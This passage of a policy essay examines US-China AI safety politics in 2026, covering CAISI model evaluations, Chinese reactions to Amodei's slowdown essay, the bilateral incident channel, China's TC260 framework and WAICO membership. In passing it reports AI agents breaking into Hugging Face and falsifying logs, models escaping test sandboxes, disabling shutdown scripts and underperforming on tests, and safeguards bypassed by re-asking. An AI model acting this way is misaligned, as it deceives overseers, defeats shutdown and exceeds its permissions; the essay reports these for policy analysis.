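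The letter is some evidence against the idea that CAISI serves a settled plan to discredit Chinese AI. A government with such a plan would want to publish the censorship results, since they are the easiest for a lay reader to understand. Khanna wanted them restored for a similar reason, to counter Chinese propaganda. But the letter does not identify which reports the administration had blocked, and some may have assessed American models.

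### Chinese replies

The renaming seems to have drawn very little comment in China. Neither the foreign ministry, Chinese AI companies nor the main state media are known to have responded, and none of the scholars who wrote at length about American deregulation appears to have based an argument on the new name. Chinese journal articles or social media posts may well discuss it. The lack of comment could be partly because Lutnick did not name China, and partly because the Action Plan soon gave critics much more to respond to.

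The assessments also seem to have received no official answer, which is more surprising because they named Chinese companies and called their products risky. The nearest thing to a response came from a Hong Kong newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the joint British and American result and said it challenged "Washington's brewing anxiety" about Chinese open-source AI. On this reading, a poor score is good news for China, because a model with little ability to carry out cyberattacks is a weak reason for restrictions. Shen did not accuse CAISI of bias, and Hong Kong's press is poor evidence of what officials in Beijing think.

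Beijing can answer an American agency quickly when it wants to. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The next day China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation". The foreign ministry's response was milder. Its spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but hoped Washington would "refrain from making unfounded accusations", as quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*.

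The ministry used the word "pretext" for an accusation of theft, not for AI safety or security testing. Beijing probably reacted differently to the FBI's accusation and CAISI's evaluation because an accusation of theft can lead to sanctions, while a CAISI score restricts nobody. A detailed reply to CAISI would also have drawn attention to the jailbreak and censorship results, and Chinese officials had little to gain from a public argument about either.

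### Safety testing or containment

Testing whether a widely used model can be hijacked is ordinary work for a safety institute, whoever made the model. This weakens the general containment reading, which the US institute's loss of the word "safety" and its order to examine rivals appear to support. Britain's institute, UK AISI, does such testing too. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier, using some of the same simulated attacks. UK AISI's cooperation on Kimi K3 also makes a purely American motive less likely, though Lu and Cai had already written that Britain used safety testing to gain influence.

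CAISI has a fairly good record of publishing results that favour China. It reported V4 Pro's lower costs, Kimi's win in mathematics and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, all of which a hostile tester could have left out. Its finding that the updated R1 was easy to jailbreak doesn't show whether it tests fairly, because an honest tester and a hostile one would both have reported it.

CAISI also runs American models through the same tests for comparison, and it tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This is some evidence against the view that safety is a pretext, since Washington expanded the testing of its own companies too.

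American and Chinese models get less equal publicity. The May announcement gives no results for any American model. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that American developers can learn of a flaw privately and fix it. Chinese developers have no such agreement with CAISI and may learn of their flaws when everyone else does. A full public report on an American model, in the same format as the one on GLM-5.2, would answer Chinese critics better than any statement about CAISI's motives.

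CAISI also compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, but tested the American models with their makers' filters switched on. CAISI discloses this and warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The choice is defensible, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but not Opus 4.8. But it means that some of the gap comes from the Chinese model being open. The natural control would be an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which CAISI had included in its 2025 sample.

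CAISI's censorship test is the hardest to defend as neutral. CAISI asked American and Chinese models the same questions but scored the answers only for agreement with Beijing's talking points. A neutral test would also count how often models repeat misleading claims that suit Washington. The test was worth running because censorship makes a model a worse source of information, but its design came from the rivalry with China.

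CAISI has published enough for outsiders to check much of the technical work. The GLM-5.2 report describes each benchmark and the settings for running the model, and CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The hijacking and safeguard tests and one of the software tests are private. Keeping them private stops developers from training on the questions, but it also prevents Z.ai from verifying its worst scores. But ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's weights are public, so a Chinese laboratory that distrusted CAISI's cyber results could run that test itself and publish its results.

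## What happened when American safety warnings returned in 2026

American warnings about AI safety returned in 2026, this time mainly from companies, while the White House still talked of winning. The warnings provide a rough test of whether Chinese commentators had objected only to Washington's talk of dominance or distrusted American power in general. If they had objected only to the talk of dominance, they should have welcomed American executives who wanted to slow down. State media and most of the experts they quoted were suspicious of the executives instead, which suggests a broader distrust. But the most prominent warning also included a call for tighter controls on China, so their reaction to the safety talk can't be fully separated from their reaction to the controls.

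### The warnings

The first shock came in April from Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could turn software flaws into complete attacks. It worried Beijing as well as Washington. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, says Chinese officials issued guidance on rogue AI agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to prevent people from using their models to write malicious code.

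The dangers became less hypothetical over the summer. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outsiders' systems without permission in four incidents during cybersecurity tests.

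Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The heads of two other frontier AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, quickly supported him. In a post reproduced in Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), Amodei described a three-part plan and said Anthropic was committing to the first part without waiting for anyone else. Under that part, Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees.

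Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He thought these measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

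Some arithmetic shows how the two requests fit together. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated in May, and both sides have been advancing at the same speed. If only the Americans slow down, to half speed, Chinese developers catch up after 16 months. If export controls halve China's speed too, the lead stays at eight months. The lead grows only if China slows down more than the United States.

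The speeds are invented, but the last step holds for any numbers. Amodei had said that he wanted to slow China and widen the gap, so Chinese readers didn't have to guess at a hidden purpose. The essay is therefore good evidence that an influential American wanted to hold China back, but weaker evidence that his concern for safety was a pretext, since people who use a pretext normally hide their real aim.

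### The replies from Beijing

In response, a *Global Times* editorial on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper said the essay's real purpose was to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global governance, as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial found a "hidden agenda" in three measures: a ban on selling chips and chipmaking machinery to China, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights from theft. Amodei had openly asked for at least the first two.

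In the headline, the editors blamed the American "tech right", a label Chinese scholars had used for the conservative investors who helped Trump get rid of safety rules. The editors were applying it to Amodei, one of the best-known supporters of safety regulation. He had urged people he knew to support Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, as the Global Times itself reported two days later.

*China Daily* followed on 14 September, calling the three executives' statements "a coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen on American AI. It compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

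On the same day, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating an executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump had already rejected the post, attributing such concerns to "very negative forces" on 13 September and calling them a "hoax" the next day.

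The essay's connection to Anthropic probably made the reaction worse. Beijing was already quarrelling with the company, which had accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models, and a Bloomberg headline of 31 August in a list kept by the Hoover Institution reads "China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key U.S.-China AI Dialogue". A similar essay by an American scientist who had no company to protect and did not ask for chip controls might have drawn a milder reaction.

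Several of the experts in the *Global Times* focused on financial motives. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem "more powerful, mysterious, and even dangerous than it actually is". If governments believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, they treat an AI company as strategic infrastructure, and its valuation rises. NDTV reported that by the end of the month Chinese media were calling the warnings "fear marketing".

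Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models, in an article that People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao had earlier described safety as one of the few subjects on which China and the United States could still have constructive contact, so evidently a Chinese scholar could suspect a company's motives and still take the subject seriously.

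Some Americans shared that suspicion. The same *Global Times* article quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei's case would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Vance called the demands for stronger regulation a "Trojan horse", implying that the big AI companies wanted rules that would keep competitors out. He had made nearly the same argument in Paris in February 2025. By September 2026, the American vice president and a Chinese nationalist tabloid both thought leading AI companies were using safety warnings to hold back competitors, and disagreed mainly about who was being harmed.

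Chinese commentary also now explicitly charged that safety was a pretext, a claim that is hard to find in Chinese texts from before 2025. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator whom the *Global Times* often quotes, accused the American companies of protecting their closed models "under the guise of security" and of turning safety into "an exclusionary barrier to entry". So critics could still make the charge after Washington's retreat in 2025. But Xiang directed it mostly at companies, and Trump's retreat had never been good evidence about them. It is also impossible to say whether the charge had spread, because nobody as prominent as Amodei is known to have published a comparable plan in 2024 for Chinese newspapers to attack.

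### Xin Qiang's complaint

On 14 September, while *China Daily* was attacking American safety talk, the *Global Times* published an article that faulted the US for neglecting safety. Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, said Americans feared that China would catch up even faster if they slowed down or regulated more tightly. Xin said they were therefore paying more attention to containing China, while "safety, governance and long-term risks are in danger of being pushed aside". Xin called this a narrow view of AI and said a winner-takes-all approach could leave the major powers without basic safeguards that keep pace with the technology.

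Xin criticized politicians. Trump had just said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. Xin argued that declaring a winner would clearly not make the shared risks disappear.

The newspaper cited Anthropic's report of the four intrusions as evidence that the risks were real, along with OpenAI's announcement on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. The newspaper's editorial a day earlier had treated Anthropic's warnings as a script for a new Cold War, but the paper accepted the company's disclosures when they showed that Washington was careless.

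Xin says that Americans neglect safety because they want to contain China, the reverse of the reading that they use safety as a pretext for containment. Because both explanations attribute American behaviour to containment, they may seem to suggest that Chinese commentators would have criticised whatever Americans did.

The newspaper article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published on 16 September, cited experts who thought that the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who refused to were both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said officials wanted to uphold American hegemony while companies wanted to hold back their competitors. "No company will actually slow down," Ma added. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not yet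 given them an overwhelming advantage.

### Whether the charges conflict

The two experts' charges conflict in one respect, so a reader can't fully agree with both. If the dangers are mostly marketing, Washington is right to ignore them and Xin has little to complain about. But if long-term risks need attention, as Xin argues, at least part of Amodei's warning is true, whatever he hoped to gain from it.

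The complaint about exclusion does not have this problem, because someone can consistently believe that the dangers are real, that managing them requires China's participation, and that both Amodei's club and Trump's race leave China out. Xin held a view like this, and warned in the same interview that AI governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages". Most of the texts from that fortnight accept that there is a danger, so they fit this position better than their headlines suggest.

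| Date | Who | Complaint about the United States | On the danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | *Global Times* editorial | Safety talk hides a plan to curb China | Excluding China raises the risk of losing control |
| 14 September | *China Daily* editorial | The executives form a club without China | China and the US should cooperate on what neither can manage alone |
| 14 September | Liu Shaoshan | Companies exaggerate for profit | Long-term risks deserve serious attention |
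| 14 September | Xin Qiang | Containment pushes safety aside | AI needs common rules and safeguards |
| 16 September | Experts quoted by Qi | Both American camps want to contain China | No country can handle AI's challenges alone |

In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September, the *Global Times* conceded in a subordinate clause that "legitimate safety concerns" required global discussion. But it wrote that the executives did not seem to be making a genuine attempt at one, because their companies were still accelerating in computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. This is a fair test of sincerity, since the companies could have slowed down.

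China's exclusion doesn't fully explain the Chinese response, however. None of these writers said that China would slow down if invited. Beijing was pushing AI into every industry, and Zhou Shuchun's China Daily column of 23 September was titled *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). China might have politely refused even an American proposal that treated both countries equally but required them to pause. Because Amodei's plan combined a slowdown with discrimination against China, the replies don't show which part Chinese commentators would have rejected on its own.

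The position of Qi's experts is also hard to test, because no American opinion about the speed of AI could be evidence against it. Ma's prediction that no company will actually slow down is more useful because events could prove it wrong.

### Chinese officials and writers who took the warnings seriously

Some Chinese officials had described similar dangers before Amodei's essay. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, a scenario close to the Hugging Face break-in. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

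On the day of the "Cold War playbook" editorial, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Chen was worried about what American models might do to China, which is a narrower fear than losing control of AI. But his call for stronger defences is hard to reconcile with "fear marketing", because he would have had less reason to make it if he thought Anthropic had exaggerated its model's powers to attract investors.

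The next day, while Guo was complaining about fearmongering, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework that noted a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* observes that Amodei had cited the same tendency when he argued for caution. The framework must have been in progress before his essay appeared, so it is better evidence of a shared concern than of his influence.

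Zhou was the most explicit of the state media writers, writing that fears that AI will outpace human control "are not entirely unfounded" and citing the Hugging Face incident as proof. Zhou also mentioned that a Chinese company helped to resolve the crisis. Hugging Face had analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. The American safety failure thus supported Chinese arguments both for taking the risk seriously and for open models.

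### The dialogue agreed in May and September

The two governments had agreed to talk about AI months before the September essay. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and on 19 May Guo confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). On 25 May, an article from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

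Some in China distrusted the invitation. Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the planned talks came out in July, state media and commentators said Trump wanted them because he feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the partnerships China had just formed at the Shanghai conference and expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. This resembles the pattern Chinese observers described in May, in which Americans want guardrails when their lead is small.

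Xi then made a state visit to Washington. At the White House on 24 September he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

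When the visit ended, the governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

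On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI "for good and for all", and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing it (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). He had used the same slogan two weeks earlier, in the statement about fearmongering. Bessent, who had negotiated for the United States, said future talks could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These are among the dangers American safety researchers stress most.

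The contrast between Guo's two statements is the best evidence that exclusion mattered. On 14 September he condemned an American plan that discussed AI risk while aiming to keep China behind. Two weeks later, on 28 September, he approved of the US discussing AI risk with China, on terms he described as respect, fairness and reciprocity. But other differences may also explain his change in tone. Amodei runs a company that Beijing dislikes, while the dialogue was part of a summit that both presidents wanted people to regard as a success. As a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo was unlikely to criticise an agreement his own president had just made.

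The agreement contained little detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, the China specialist who had commented on the Politburo session, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold, such as an agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

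Trump also made clear that he would not share much. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He refused to slow AI development, adding, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." It is unclear whether "they" meant the Chinese or his critics at home. Either way, he thought the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, just as the *Global Times* thought a slowdown would deprive China of its chance to catch up.

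### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued its rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

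Xi had already used the phrase about human control in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September, so repeating it in Shenzhen does not show a change of mind, only that a new chip rule was not enough to make him drop the subject. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Beijing was evidently willing to keep the safety talks separate from its grievance about containment, at least while it was hosting.

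The American version was more specific. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua's wording, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports alongside his, refers to human control in general and does not mention the military. In the same interview, Bessent said that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

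Trump told the regional summit that superintelligence was almost entirely positive but had some bad elements that needed care. He also said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* contrasted this with Xi's call for coordination, and reported that eight weeks after announcing the incident channel, the two sides still had to settle its details.

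### What would count against the containment reading

The November rule fits the general containment reading. So does Trump's suggestion to Fox News that week that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That is close to what Lu and Cai meant by locking in the gap. The dialogue is only slight evidence against the claim that Washington uses every means it has, because talking requires little of Washington and Trump had promised to share almost nothing.

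Stronger evidence against the containment reading would be an American sacrifice, such as relaxing a chip control because Chinese developers had met a safety standard, without getting money or rare earths in return. An invitation for China to join the international network of testing institutes, with a vote on how to test models, would be almost as strong. Chinese delegates had complained about that network since Paris.

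American companies could also supply evidence against the charge that their safety talk is a pretext. If Anthropic or OpenAI delayed a finished model for several months on safety grounds while Chinese developers were catching up, Ma's prediction would be wrong and a commercial motive would be much less plausible. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a small step in this direction, since it burdens Anthropic but not China. But Xiang told the *Global Times* that such evaluators would help a few American companies dominate rule-making. The companies could test Xiang's claim by letting Chinese specialists help choose the evaluators' methods.

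The incident channel may provide the clearest case, because a government that saw safety only as a weapon would use it to complain about Chinese models and keep quiet about its own. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and Washington reported it before Beijing had noticed, Washington would be giving a rival embarrassing information for the sake of safety. Both governments would probably keep such a report secret, so the Chinese commentators who most needed to know about it might never find out.

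## Whether China's record and other countries' responses support its claim

China's claim to govern AI responsibly depends partly on how it treats its own developers and partly on whether other governments accept the claim. By late 2026 China controlled public AI services more tightly than the United States did, but most of its binding rules were not about catastrophic risk. Its new international organisation had 38 founding members, few of which had much of an AI industry.

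### Binding rules

China's main control is what officials call registration. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This works much like approval, because officials can hold a service back. The United States has no similar requirement, since Trump's framework of June 2026 is voluntary.

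Registration mostly protects against risks other than disaster. The technical standard behind the assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, including banned political content, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The measures also exempt developers that do not offer their model to the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. Registration shows responsibility in the sense of state control, but it does little to address safety researchers' concerns about dangers such as biological weapons.

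No Chinese law requires developers to test whether a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons, although officials know about the danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the government's white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but not comparable risks. By September 2026, the internet regulator had warned about AI and biology. American federal law does not require such tests either, since CAISI's tests depend on agreements with companies. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews notes that state laws, such as California's, and companies' own policies partly fill this gap.

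China passed up one chance to write such duties into law when it first revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The revision added an article on AI, but the article gives developers no new obligations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the state instead promises to support research, provide data and computing power, and improve its monitoring of risks.

Chinese regulators write binding rules about AI when a harm worries them enough. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners and family members for children. The regulators dropped some draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, but they strengthened the parts on children. The lack of a rule on weapons is probably a matter of priorities, since the state is clearly able to make one.

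China's next binding rule may cover AI agents. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the world's first such standard, according to a Reuters article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

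### The framework of September 2026

China's fullest official statement on AI risk is a voluntary safety framework. TC260, a standards committee that works under the internet regulator, has published an edition every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the 2025 edition "is not a binding regulatory document" but might show which standards and regulations were coming. TC260 drafted the third edition with research institutes and companies and released it on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)).

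TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has become much more concrete about losing control of AI. The 2024 version said that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. Version 3.0 (2026) cites industry reports of models that have already disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose after noticing a test, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. It concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust safety test results.

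They are also fairly candid about open-source models, which Chinese diplomats promote abroad. They write that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. They criticise closed models too, because outsiders find it hard to audit rules that one company sets alone.

Other passages are less reassuring for advocates of caution. The statement of principles makes promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), although the same paragraph calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. The committee's list of risks inherent in AI includes "certain countries" using export controls and technological monopolies to "maliciously" cut off the supply of chips and software.

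A hospital that depends on AI is in danger if its supplier disappears. But the committee's technical list of hazards includes the word "maliciously", which is a judgement about American motives. The general reading of American policy as containment has thus become part of Chinese safety policy. An American official could make the same charge against Beijing that Chinese commentators make against the United States, that it is using safety to win an argument about chips.

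The committee's idea of risk is also broader than the American one. According to OhmyNews, the Chinese text includes cognitive warfare, threats to ideological security and damage to cultural diversity, which American documents leave out. In an appendix, the committee's principles of trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, both of which would be unusual in a Western safety standard.

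On 15 September, a day after the framework's release, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when asked about warnings from American researchers. He also cited China's efforts to improve its laws and ethics rules (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). He did not mention that companies may ignore the framework.

### What companies publish

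Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese AI companies published safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. Half is a modest share for a country that claims to lead on governance. The count also doesn't show how well the models did or whether the tests covered the worst dangers.

The closest comparison with American companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside reviewers grade developers for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI. No Chinese company reached the top three. But the reviewers praised China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, and its voluntary risk-management standards, which gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western ones.

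By the summer of 2026, safety seemed to vary less between countries than between companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) failed xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The institute concluded that inadequate safety "is a global problem, not a regional one". The best American companies do more than the best Chinese ones, mainly by choice. Chinese law sets a higher minimum on some points, but DeepSeek's grade suggests that a company can meet it and still be careless.

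Outside tests support that grade. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a user could get past DeepSeek's safeguards on cyberattacks simply by asking again, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the same institute's test environment in August 2026, although American models had also escaped from theirs that summer. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards, and published the result in a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. It probably would not have done so if it wanted only to advertise Chinese AI.

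Some companies became more careful in the autumn of 2026. In its September and October headlines, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentioned a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyber offence. Z.ai and Moonshot may have been responding to CAISI, which had found gaps in both companies' safeguards in July, or to their own regulator.

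### CnAISDA after Paris

CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, has mostly held meetings since its launch in Paris. Its most visible achievement at home was hosting the World AI Conference's first plenary session on safety, in July 2025 (Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025)). Three months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) judged in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it had brought together leading experts but faced obstacles in turning ambition into influence. Unlike the British and American institutes, which regularly publish tests of models, CnAISDA is not known to have published any under its own name.

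The network's members have been busier. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety, and an official from CAICT, another member, became a vice-chair. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou asked it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluations (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and invited companies to join a new round in 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* had earlier compared three Chinese evaluations and found CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates".

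The people behind CnAISDA have gained influence over Chinese standards, but largely through other bodies. This may work well for safety in China, but it is less useful to foreign institutes that want a single Chinese partner with enough staff to run a joint test.

### Who joined WAICO

China's international claim rests mainly on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. No country announced it would join until representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms the number and lists officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories.

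The full list of signatories appears in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, published by Supercar Blondie, a website known mainly for cars. The list matches the regional totals in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Eight more governments signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry notice republished by Fudan University.

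| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
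| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These lists add up to 37 countries. On 9 November Guo said there were 38 founding members, so at least one more had joined by then. He also said China was the first to ratify the agreement (Xinhua). China's legislature had done so on 6 November, less than four months after the signing.

The group's membership extends beyond China's friends. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are large democracies that deal with both China and the US, and Vietnam has long disputed territory with China. But The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* reports that the only other members in the top 30 of a British index of AI capacity are Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th). An agreement among these governments would bind hardly any of the companies that build the most capable models, except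 the Chinese ones.

### What members take on

The foreign ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua reported on 19 July that WAICO's priority is helping developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the role of the United Nations and its development goals.

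The planned work that Xinhua describes does not include testing models, reporting accidents or holding back a dangerous release. Xinhua also reassured governments that joining would not place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development or affect their cooperation with anyone else. These terms make it easy for a country like Indonesia to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of a commitment to safety.

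TC260's September framework names WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety, where countries could align their rules and technical standards and work towards a global framework. WAICO may take on this role, but in November China was still promising to get it running.

### Who stayed out

None of the 37 named signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India did not join either (Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*), which hurts an organisation that presents itself as responding to the Global South. India had hosted its own AI summit in February, and 86 countries, including the United States and China, supported its closing declaration (The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026)). That is more than twice as many as have joined WAICO, though the comparison is a little unfair because endorsing a declaration commits a government to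 less than joining an organisation. US support for the declaration does show that Washington had not withdrawn from AI diplomacy altogether, although some Chinese commentary implies that it had.

Singapore explained its hesitation in public. Its digital minister told parliament on 9 September that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China. The minister also said that South-East Asia's regional bloc, ASEAN, had no common position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, the American supply-chain scheme, and that one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives were not very meaningful (MDDI (2026)). By then seven ASEAN members had signed up to WAICO. As a small trading state that ranks third in the same AI index, Singapore is evidently not basing its decision on which great power is more responsible.

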